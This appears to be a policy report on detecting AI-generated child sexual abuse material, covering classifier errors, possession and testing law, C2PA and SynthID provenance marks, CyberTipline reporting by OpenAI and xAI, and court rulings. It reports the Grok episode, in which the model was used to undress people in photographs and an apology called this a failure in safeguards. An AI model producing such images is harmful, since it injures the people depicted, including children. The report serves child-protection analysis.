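### What happens when a classifier is wrong

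The best-known mistake involved Google. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021 his young son had a painful infection, and a nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment. Mark took them on his phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

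Two days after taking the photographs, Mark lost access to his account. Google's classifier had flagged the pictures as possible abuse, and the company reported him. He lost his email, contacts and family photographs. Google was also his mobile provider, so he lost his phone number too. He explained the medical reason in an appeal, which Google rejected.

San Francisco police obtained a warrant for Mark's Google data, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. Hill also found a father in Houston who had almost the same experience after photographing his son for a doctor.

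Human review did not prevent the mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures, and that a later check of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it might show his wife and son on an ordinary morning. A reviewer who did not know about the appointment had only the pictures to judge by. The classifier may have worked as intended by sending an unusual picture of a naked child to a person for a decision.

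Google has since worked with Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health on guidelines meant to help reviewers judge age more accurately and distinguish medical pictures from others. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material* adds that they should make decisions more consistent across companies. The guidelines should help when a picture's medical purpose is visible, but a parent's close-up taken at home may not show it.

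More recent cases are harder to trace to a particular technology. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had banned users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored three people's accounts after the BBC contacted its press office, and more than 100 others told the BBC that they had also been wrongly banned. Meta did not explain what had caused the errors, so a classifier may not have been responsible. The cases do show that ordinary appeals can fail even when a company will reverse its decision after a journalist asks.

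Mistakes may soon have more severe consequences in Britain. Under Ofcom's new rules, platforms must permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images. A medical photograph is not CSAM, so the rule should not apply to someone like Mark, but a platform that misjudges the picture could still ban him.

The IWF supports detecting unknown material but says there must be human oversight and strong ways to correct false positives. Google had a reviewer and an appeal process in 2021, but Mark had no one outside the company who could review the evidence and order Google to restore his account.

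### The law on possession

Collecting CSAM is normally a crime, so researchers generally cannot gather examples and publish them for others to check, as they can in most fields. US federal law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but that is too few to build a training set. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, companies that find CSAM on their own services may keep reported material for more than a year if they do so to reduce child exploitation online. A large platform can therefore build up examples that a university or a small company could not lawfully collect.

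A developer can also break the law by accident. In 2025, 404 Media reported on an app developer who had uploaded the NudeNet dataset to Google Drive to test software for detecting nudity. He did not know that the dataset contained abuse images. Google found them and suspended his account, then restored it after the reporter asked about the case.

Testing an image generator also carries a legal risk, because a successful test may produce an illegal picture. *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, an existing British provision, protects someone who can prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company would have to persuade a court of that after it had already made the image.

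In the United States, legality depends on the image. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a district court ruling that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM but not its production. That protection would not cover a tester who deliberately tries to make a model generate such material.

AISI says most companies have used indirect and imperfect methods to test their models. The British minister responsible for the new legislation told the opposition that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

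### Authorised testing in Britain

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a secretary of state create a defence for authorised testers. These testers could check whether someone had made or adapted a tool to produce illegal images, or whether a general tool could produce them. The defence can cover abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, AI developers and charities such as the IWF could become testers.

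The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. Testers have no new protection until Parliament approves those regulations and a minister authorises the testers. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult industry, police, academics and child-safety groups on the conditions, which are meant to prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

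The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that the details should be left to regulations because AI changes quickly. It also recognises that an authorised organisation might ignore its safety conditions, so the regulations can make a breach a criminal offence punishable by a fine. They can also require testers to pay for supervision.

The IWF welcomed the change and wants to act as an independent auditor of models before and after their release. The children's charity NSPCC also supported it but argued that testing should be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Voluntary testing is a serious gap in the British plan, since a careless developer can decline it. Even compulsory testing could not rule out misuse, because offenders can change a downloadable model after its release, as AISI points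 out.

The Act does less for classifiers than for image generators. Its definition of testing concerns whether a technology can create illegal material, and does not mention training or testing software that detects such material. A classifier could benefit indirectly if an image service used it to block illegal output, because an authorised tester could then measure how often abuse images get past it. The results, if testers were allowed to release them, would provide some of the evidence on synthetic images that Thorn and Google have not published. The regulations and other laws would determine whether developers could then use the test images to train a better classifier.

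### Proposals for an American safe harbour

The United States has no equivalent system of authorised testers. The legal protection for companies that report CSAM does not cover generating new images for a test.

In 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act. The bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on screening training data for CSAM, and would give developers who follow it limited protection from liability. That could encourage more companies to search their data, as Amazon did. The bill does not address the legal risk of testing what a finished model can produce.

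Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who criticised NCMEC's statistics on AI, has called for Congress to protect companies that test their models in good faith. The argument is that fear of the law keeps developers from looking for weaknesses they could fix, while offenders, who are already breaking the law, can look for them freely. A safe harbour would also stop companies from blaming the law when they release a model without proper tests.

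There are good reasons to keep any protection narrow. A successful test creates an abuse image, which might resemble a real child and could leak. Someone caught with illegal pictures might claim to have been testing a model. If the protection covered civil claims as well as prosecution, it could stop victims from suing a developer that had tested carelessly.

Britain approves testers in advance to guard against people falsely using testing as an excuse. This is safer than protecting anyone who claims good faith, but it could exclude small developers and independent researchers, who may find problems that a company has missed. If the United States adopted a similar system, testers with federal protection could still be prosecuted under state CSAM laws unless Congress overrode those laws.

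## Watermarks and provenance records

A classifier can estimate whether a new picture shows abuse, but police also need to know whether a camera or a generative model made it. Developers can help police tell the difference by attaching signed provenance records to files and hiding watermarks in images.

### How often companies label AI images

From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labelled roughly 158,000 files as AI-generated, about 14 times the 11,000 that companies labelled. NCMEC considers these labels critical to how police prioritise and investigate reports.

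Companies had no box for this until NCMEC added one to the CyberTipline form in October 2023. That probably explains little of the gap, since NCMEC received only 4,700 AI-related reports of any kind that year. A more likely reason is that platforms often have only the picture to judge from. The staff's labels are also judgements, so the true number could be higher or lower than 158,000. If generated pictures carried a readable mark, a platform's software could tick the box without anyone guessing.

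### How a C2PA record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. imgkey, a website that explains the standard, describes how the parts of a record fit together. When an image generator that follows the standard produces a picture, its software does the following:

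1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, for example that an AI model made the picture.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, leaving out the part of the file that will hold the record.
3. It gathers the hashes of the assertions and the picture into a short document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have, and may add a time-stamp from a trusted service.
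5. It stores the assertions, claim and signature together in the file. C2PA calls this bundle a manifest.

Anyone with suitable software can then check the record. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out the steps:

1. The software finds the most recent manifest in the file, and the claim inside it.
2. It uses the signer's public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the matching private key produced the signature.
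3. It checks the time-stamp and whether anyone has revoked the signer's credentials.
4. It recomputes the hashes of the assertions and compares them with those in the claim.
5. It repeats the checks for any earlier files that went into the picture and have records of their own.
6. It recomputes the hash of the picture itself.

If someone changes a single pixel, the last hash no longer matches and the check fails. The check also fails if someone copies the record from another picture.

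A valid provenance record shows who signed its statements and that nobody has altered the file since. It does not prove that the statements are true, so an investigator has to decide whether to trust the signer. C2PA maintains a list of trusted signers to help with that decision.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many programs discard the record when they save a picture. The standard therefore also lets companies link a record to a watermark or a perceptual hash, which imgkey calls a soft binding. If the record is missing from the file, software can use the soft binding to look for a stored copy of it.

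### How SynthID works

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its SynthID watermark in August 2023. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain how the version for images works:

1. After a model has generated a picture, a neural network called the encoder makes small changes to its pixels. People should not be able to see them.
2. The encoder can also hide a short message in the changes, known as the payload. A payload of eight bits could distinguish 256 sources.
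3. To look for the mark, a second network, the decoder, examines a picture and gives it a score. It does not need the original picture for comparison.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the detector reports a watermark. Engineers choose the threshold by testing the decoder on unmarked pictures until false positives are as rare as they want.

The mark has to survive everyday edits, so the engineers include such edits in the training. Let *x* be a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *τ* a randomly chosen edit, such as cropping or compression. Training looks for the *f* and *g* that make the fewest mistakes when the decoder examines *τ*(*f*(*x*)), an edited picture with a mark, and *τ*(*x*), an edited picture without one. The encoder must also keep each marked picture close to the original:

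*d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *d* measures how different two pictures look, and *ε* is the largest difference allowed. A larger *ε* would make the mark easier to detect after editing, but also easier to see. A longer payload is harder to recover, because the decoder has to get more information from the same small changes.

Unlike a C2PA record, the watermark stays in the pixels when someone takes a screenshot. But it holds much less information, and people can read it only with the matching decoder.

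### What the marks can tell an investigator

| Result | What it suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid C2PA record from an AI tool | The signer states that the tool made or altered the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the picture is abusive, and whether the maker used a real child's image |
| SynthID watermark detected | A tool that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file | The same |
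| No record or watermark | Very little | Whether the file is a photograph or generated |

A mark can help police decide which images to investigate first. If a picture came from an AI tool, perhaps no child in it is in immediate danger, and officers can turn to a photograph that may show current abuse. Amazon, which marks the output of its own image models, lists this as a benefit of provenance technology. A record that identifies the tool also shows police which company might have information about the user.

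A marked picture may still involve a real child, because someone could have made it by altering a photograph of abuse or sexualising a school portrait. NCMEC counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. If police treated every marked image as low priority, they could miss some of these children.

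A watermark detector gives the same result for a generated landscape as for generated CSAM, so a platform still needs a classifier or a moderator to identify abusive images.

False positives can do more harm in watermark detection than in hash matching, because they could move a photograph of a real victim down the queue, whereas an incorrect hash match wastes a reviewer's time. If all 29.4 million images that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unmarked, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which researchers often use to compare watermarks, would wrongly flag about 29,400 of them as watermarked. A detector for this purpose would need a stricter threshold, even if it then missed more of the generated images.

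### Who marks images now

Google marks all the images its AI models generate. Google reported in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, which covers the first half of 2025, that it had applied its SynthID watermark to more than 10 billion pieces of content. The figure had reached 180 billion by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

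Google opened its SynthID detector to the public that month. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the website can recognise marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Support for Apple's marks is due soon, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Amazon has its own watermark and detector, and its image models also attach C2PA records by default.

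Other companies have promised to mark their output under a European code of practice. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for AI developers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI had not signed. Amazon had not signed either, so a company that is not a signatory may still mark its images.

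### How well marks survive reposting

Gowal and colleagues note that C2PA records are often lost by accident because they are separate from the picture. Watermarks do much better in the developers' tests. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on pictures after a wide range of common edits. According to Rijo, it detected 99.72% of the marks in a worst-case comparison at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the next best method detected 83.37%.

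This is good evidence that a watermark can survive resizing or compression. But Google tested its own product, using edits its researchers chose. A picture shared across several apps may go through a combination of changes that the test did not include. Gowal and colleagues also found some pictures harder to mark well, including black-and-white images and sparse drawings. Google advises uploading the best available copy to its detector because heavy compression and editing make the result less accurate.

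There is little independent evidence on how many marks survive on real platforms. According to *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025), TikTok automatically labelled about 5.5 million AI videos in 30 European countries in the first half of 2025, and users labelled another 8.7 million. TikTok had recently extended its use of C2PA records, so some of the automatic labels may have come from them. The figures do not show how many videos had lost their marks before upload, or how many AI videos nobody labelled.

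Some people also remove marks deliberately. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Offenders have a strong reason to remove marks, so marks probably survive less often on abuse images than on ordinary ones.

### Models that people run themselves

The main gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SynthID for images adds its watermark in a separate step after a picture is finished. Google can ensure that this step runs on its own servers, but a developer cannot ensure that it runs on someone else's computer. Since offenders prefer open-weight models, watermarks are likely to be missing where police most need them.

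C2PA records have a related problem. A company can protect its private key on a server, but if it puts the key in software that people download, someone may extract it and sign false records. The European *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) exempts signatories from protecting the key where the setting does not allow it, for example when a model runs locally.

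Developers could instead train a model to watermark every picture it produces. The first draft of the code suggested this for open-weight models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version only recommends building watermarks into models, according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ. A built-in watermark would be harder to avoid than one added in a separate step, but offenders often train models further on their own images, which might weaken the mark. It would also not affect unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

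These gaps limit what police can learn from an unmarked picture. Suppose NCMEC receives 1,000 new images, 200 generated and 800 photographs, and its detector never falsely reports a mark. The table shows how the results depend on the share of generated images with a readable mark.

| Generated images with a readable mark | Images marked | Images unmarked | Share of unmarked images that are generated |
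|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 980 | 18% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| 90% | 180 | 820 | 2% |

Before the check, each image had a 20% chance of being generated. If only 10% of generated images have readable marks, an unmarked image still has an 18% chance, so police learn almost nothing from the check. If 90% have them, an unmarked image is very probably a photograph. Neither NCMEC nor the IWF appears to have published the share of AI-generated CSAM that has readable marks. It is probably lower than for AI images in general, because the companies that mark their output also tend to block requests for abuse images.

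Software can also look for signs of AI generation in pictures that have no mark. The European code leaves this optional because the methods are not mature enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

### Marking laws

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that it can be detected as AI-generated or altered. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

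The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show regulators another way that they meet the legal duty. The code requires most images and videos to carry both a signed record and an invisible watermark. It does not name C2PA, but IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed records.

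California's AI Transparency Act covers developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must add to each file a hidden disclosure identifying the company, the system and the time of creation, and must offer a free detector. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to look for provenance data in the files they distribute, and bars websites that host AI models for download from knowingly offering ones that do not add the disclosures.

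The rule for hosting websites is the most relevant to open-weight models, because it could make models that don't mark their output harder to find. It cannot stop people from sharing those models privately or from turning off the marking after downloading a model. The European duty is similarly limited because it applies to companies that put AI systems on the market. An offender who adapts a model at home and shares it through a dark-web forum is unlikely to comply.

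### Whether platforms could share detectors

Companies can search a shared hash list on their own computers. C2PA records could work much the same way, because every company can use the same public list of trusted signers. Watermark detectors are harder to share. Each one reads only its own developer's mark, and developers keep the details secret because people could use them to remove or forge marks.

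To check an upload for every known watermark, a platform would currently have to query each company's detector in turn. One solution is for many developers to use the same watermark. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID to work with any image model partly for this reason, and its public detector already covers four companies.

Platforms cannot use that website to check all their uploads because it has daily limits and its terms ban bulk checks by software. Investigators could not safely use it for suspected CSAM either, because uploading an abuse image would give Google a copy and could itself break the law. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. To check these images, NCMEC would need a detector on its own computers or a special legal arrangement with the developers.

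The European code requires signatories to give the public a free way to check for their marks, although smaller companies may charge if the service is expensive to run. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, through either a common standard that sends each query to the right detector or a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use. A signpost would save a great deal of work, but one stored in the metadata would often disappear along with the C2PA record.

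Sending each query to the right detector would also reduce mistakes. If a platform ran ten detectors on every picture, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, an unmarked picture would have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰) of setting off at least one. For NCMEC's 29.4 million images, that would mean up to about 290,000 false detections, compared with up to 29,400 if each image went to only one detector.

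Another option in the code is for companies to keep a log of what their models produce. A company could store a perceptual hash of each generated picture, and others could compare suspicious files with the list. The list would contain synthetic images instead of abusive ones, and matching would still work if a picture had lost its marks. The storage would be manageable, since 180 billion PDQ hashes at 32 bytes each would take up about 5.8 terabytes. But such a long list would produce more accidental matches, and it would still leave out pictures that people had made on their own computers.

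### Records that identify users

Provenance technology can also identify people. *Identity Assertion*, a specification from CAWG, which develops extensions to C2PA, describes how to link a provenance record to a named person or organisation. A watermark could carry a number that identifies a user's account, and the user would not be able to see it.

An account number embedded in the picture could help police, because many CyberTipline reports lack enough information to trace anyone and the number would remain after the file moved to another platform. But the same number would be in every lawful picture the person made. A government could use it to identify who made a political cartoon, and a leaked database could expose people who published anonymously for their own safety.

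In the code, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to add more detail to their records but to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. They also recommend storing any such information separately from the statement that AI made the file.

For detecting CSAM, it seems better for a watermark to show that a picture came from an AI tool without identifying the user. Police need to know that origin to decide which report to investigate first, but they do not need the user's name for that. Identifying marks would mostly affect innocent users, since offenders can run unmarked models at home. When someone uses a model on a company's servers, the company may already have account records that link the user to the picture, and police can request them.

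## Reports from AI services about prompts and outputs

A company that runs a model on its own servers can report the user's request, any picture uploaded with it and the model's output, as well as account records.

### What an AI service can see

Suppose a man uploads a girl's school photograph to an image generator and gets a sexualised version after several attempts. He then posts it on a social network. If both companies noticed, they could report different things:

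| Information | Social network | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| His account and internet address | Yes | Yes |
| The finished picture | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a model made it | Only from a mark or a moderator's judgement | Yes |
| The school photograph | No | Yes |
| What he asked for | No | Yes |
| Earlier requests that the model refused | No | Yes |

The school photograph may be the most useful item because it could help police identify the girl. His requests could also help. In the earlier Stanford study of the CyberTipline, officers could not tell from two similar reports which user was also abusing a child. A request that describes a child in the user's own home would be a reason to investigate that report first.

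The service still has to detect what the user is doing. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company compares uploads with hashes from Thorn and from its own child-safety team, and runs Thorn's classifier on them to look for new abuse images. Other software examines the prompts, and trained staff review an exchange only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI bans users who upload or request CSAM and reports them to NCMEC.

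OpenAI has found people uploading abuse images and asking ChatGPT to describe them in detail, or using them in sexual role-play. Even if the request is new, the image may already be on a hash list, in which case existing hash matching works as well as it does on a social network.

An AI company does not always know who a user is. Many people use OpenAI's models through other developers' apps, and the developer may be the only one with the user's details. OpenAI tells the developer about the user and expects the developer to ban the user. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the app.

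### What the 2025 reports contained

NCMEC divides the more than 400,000 AI-related reports it received in 2025, not counting Amazon's, as follows:

| Subject of the report | Reports | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 3% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 2% |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ | 8% |
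| Users altering a CSAM file or otherwise engaging with it, without text prompts | 145,000+ | 37% |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chats | 3,000+ | 1% |
| Not enough information to tell | 200,000+ | 50% |

About three quarters of the reports, excluding unclear ones, concerned a CSAM file without text prompts. Hash matching could have caught many of these files, but NCMEC does not say how many were already on a hash list and how many a classifier or a person had found.

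The phrase "without text prompts" is also ambiguous. The user may have typed nothing, or the company may have left the prompt out of its report. If the prompt is missing, police cannot tell whether the user wanted the picture described, sharpened or made more extreme.

NCMEC's annual report says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. That figure is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table, so about four fifths of it comes from the category in which some users may only have uploaded an old abuse image.

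The number of unclear reports has also changed, from the more than 133,000 given by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 to a later figure of 200,000. The change looks like a correction. With the earlier figure, the categories, including Amazon's 1.1 million reports, added up to about 1.43 million, although NCMEC had announced a total of 1.5 million. The later figure brings the sum to almost exactly 1.5 million.

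Some researchers still count every AI-related report as a report of generated material. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, gives more than 440,000 reports of generated material for the first half of 2025. Without Amazon's reports about training data, there were only about 105,000 AI-related reports in those months, and many of those did not concern generated images either.

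### Reporting by OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI and xAI are among the largest reporters that offer AI models to the public.

| Company | Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| xAI | All of 2025 | More than 135,000 | Not given |
| xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | More than 127,000 | Not given |

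OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but the pieces of content rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the rise in reports came from each one covering less content. Growth over the next year was much slower, at 69%. The figures for 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), and the latest ones come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

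Even the content figures are not counts of distinct images, because OpenAI may report the same piece more than once if it appears in several accounts (OpenAI, 2025). The company also sends supplemental reports with more information about the worst cases, such as ongoing sexual abuse of a child. These may contain no new file, which could explain why it now sends slightly more reports than pieces of content.

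xAI's difficulty was the quality of its reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, more than 90% of those it sent in 2025 were at first inactionable because they said too little about the user. xAI knew what people had asked its models for, but police could not trace most of them.

In a letter to the Senate, Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, wrote that the company heard about the problem in late 2025 and promptly arranged a meeting. By 10 January 2026 it had sent fuller reports on 28,255 users. NCMEC, however, says that it met staff at xAI's headquarters and then had to take the matter to X Corp., the related company that runs the social network X, before xAI resubmitted its past reports.

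If the resubmission covered all the 2025 reports, xAI had sent nearly five reports per user on average. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of suspects.

Fernández says that every report in 2026 contains the improved data, which includes names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI has them, and internet addresses and session records. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, most reports included a location by August, and xAI had begun to add the prompts used to generate images. These changes should make the reports much more useful, though neither source gives the share that police can now act on.

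xAI was sending about 1,130 reports a day in early 2026, three times its average for 2025. More people may have been misusing its models, or the company may have become better at catching them. The total may also include some of the reports it resubmitted in January.

NCMEC lists twelve companies whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to work out where the offence happened. Four are AI businesses: xAI, Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies and the image-generation company Invoke AI. None of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports in 2025 had usable location information.

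### Grok's sexualised images

At the start of 2026, xAI faced criticism because people were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes an apology that called the matter "a failure in safeguards" and said it had potentially broken US laws on CSAM. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

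The apology acknowledges a serious fault but does not say how many of the pictures showed children or how many met the legal definition of CSAM. Fernández's letter says that xAI monitors public interactions with Grok and is investing in ways to prevent misuse, but it does not mention the episode.

Reporting a user does not undo the harm if the model has already made the image. A large number of reports could come from a service that refuses nearly all illegal requests, or from one that often fulfils them and then reports the user. Readers could tell these apart only if the company published how many of its reports concern images its model produced. The totals from OpenAI and xAI do not show this.

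### What the law requires AI services to report

In its letter, xAI accepts that it has obligations under section 2258A, the reporting law. The duty is clear when a user uploads a photograph of abuse, even if the model refuses to do anything with it. Other cases depend on how federal law defines the material:

| What the service finds | Must it report? |
|---|---|
| A photograph of abuse uploaded with a prompt | Yes |
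| A realistic generated image of an identifiable child | Yes |
| A realistic generated image of an imaginary child | Yes, if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real one |
| A text request that the model refused | Unclear, but the company may report it |
| A drawing of an imaginary child | Generally no |

Federal law defines child pornography to include computer images that are "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, so a service that finds one must report it even if it doesn't know whether the child exists. Pfefferkorn confirms in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) that the duty applies to both AI-generated and real material. Drawings usually fall under the child obscenity statute, which the reporting requirement in section 2258A does not cover.

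When a service refuses a text request, there is no image to report. Trying to produce CSAM is also a crime, but whether typing a prompt counts as an attempt would depend on the facts. Under Section 2258A, companies may, but need not, report CSAM offences that someone may be planning. OpenAI reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads. It bans users for sexual stories about minors, but reports them only when apparent CSAM is involved.

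A company may have to report an image that someone cannot be prosecuted for owning. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor. The government had argued that virtual images could be used to seduce children, encouraged abuse, sustained the market for real material and made cases involving real children harder to prove. The court rejected all four arguments because making the images had not involved abusing a child. Its decision did not cover altered pictures of real children, which it considered closer to ordinary CSAM.

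Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which bans obscene images of minors even if the child does not exist. Congress also adopted the current "indistinguishable from" wording, which the Supreme Court has not directly ruled on.

### United States v. Anderegg

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered whether the government could use section 1466A against a man who kept AI-generated images at home (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). According to the allegations in the court's opinion, Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent a child apparently AI-generated abuse images. The user had told the child in messages that he made them with Stable Diffusion. Police traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. Prosecutors say he generated hundreds of images on his own laptop.

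Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld that decision.

The ruling, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full, relies on two older Supreme Court cases. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that the state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it made an exception for CSAM showing real children, to protect the victims. The government conceded that Anderegg's pictures did not show a real child, so the court applied *Stanley*.

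The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply, because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. It also rejected the argument that *Stanley* protects only obscene material involving adults, because *Stanley* had depended on the privacy of the home. The Supreme Court had already rejected the government's remaining arguments in *Ashcroft*, including the argument that generated images are difficult to tell from real ones.

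*Ashcroft* had left open the possibility of stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse, but the court found that the government had largely repeated its earlier arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive.

All three judges expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, and two of them asked the Supreme Court for guidance. These two suggested that demand for AI-generated images could increase demand for real CSAM on which to train models. That would make the case more like *Osborne*, but there is little evidence for it. LAION-5B contained some abuse images, but that does not show that developers or offenders create a market for new ones. The two judges acknowledged that the record was insufficient to settle the matter.

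Anderegg still faces the other charges, and the ruling does not protect images of real children. It may not help users of online services, because they receive each picture over the internet. In *United States v. Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, according to Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. That is consistent with *Anderegg* because *Stanley* protects having obscene material at home but not obtaining it.

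The ruling also leaves the reporting duty unchanged. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, predicted that platforms would overload the reporting system by reporting every such image, whether or not the Constitution protected it.

### The 2025 Stanford study

In May 2025 Grossman and Pfefferkorn published a study of how people were dealing with AI-generated CSAM. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025, including staff of AI companies and other platforms, teachers, police, lawmakers and victims. They also examined state laws and documents from four school districts.

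According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms reported the CSAM they found but did not systematically try to work out whether a model had made it, leaving NCMEC and police to do so. Frontline staff thought AI-generated material was still rare on their platforms. The researchers could not establish how common it was for pupils to make fake nudes of each other, but most schools were not warning pupils about the apps used to make them.

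The finding that the material was rare may already be out of date. The interviews ended in early 2025, and OpenAI sent more reports in the first half of that year than NCMEC had received about AI from all sources in 2024. But OpenAI's totals include uploads of old images and requests that its models refused, so they do not contradict what social platform staff said about the images they were seeing.

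Pfefferkorn explains in Techdirt why the companies did not label files. Labelling would require moderators to spend longer looking at disturbing pictures, and one employee called the AI-generated ones "images out of nightmares". Staff also feared labelling a photograph of a real victim as synthetic, which could lead police to put the case aside. Most still thought they could recognise AI images by eye, but one said that even with considerable effort it was extremely hard to tell whether such an image was based on a real child.

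An AI service can avoid much of this uncertainty when it reports its own model's output. If it kept a record of the request, it knows that the model made the image and which photograph the user supplied, so nobody has to work this out from the image itself.

### What a better report form would record

The CyberTipline form's single "Generative AI" box cannot show any of this. Pfefferkorn, who wants NCMEC to replace it, points out that the form also has no specific field for a hash match. A more useful form would ask:

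| Question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Did the file come from an upload, a model's output, a post or training data? | Whether there is a user to investigate |
| What did the user ask for, in their own words? | What they wanted, and perhaps whether they know the child |
| Did the model produce an image, refuse or only describe one? | Whether new abuse material exists |
| Which listed hash did the file match, if any? | Whether NCMEC already knows the image |
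| How does the company know that a model made it? | Whether the label comes from the company's own records or from someone's guess |
| Is there an original photograph? | Whether police can identify a real child |

The form should also accept "unknown" as an answer, so that a company does not have to guess whether a child is real. Large services could fill in most of the fields automatically from their own logs. A small company may not keep such records and would need a short version of the form.

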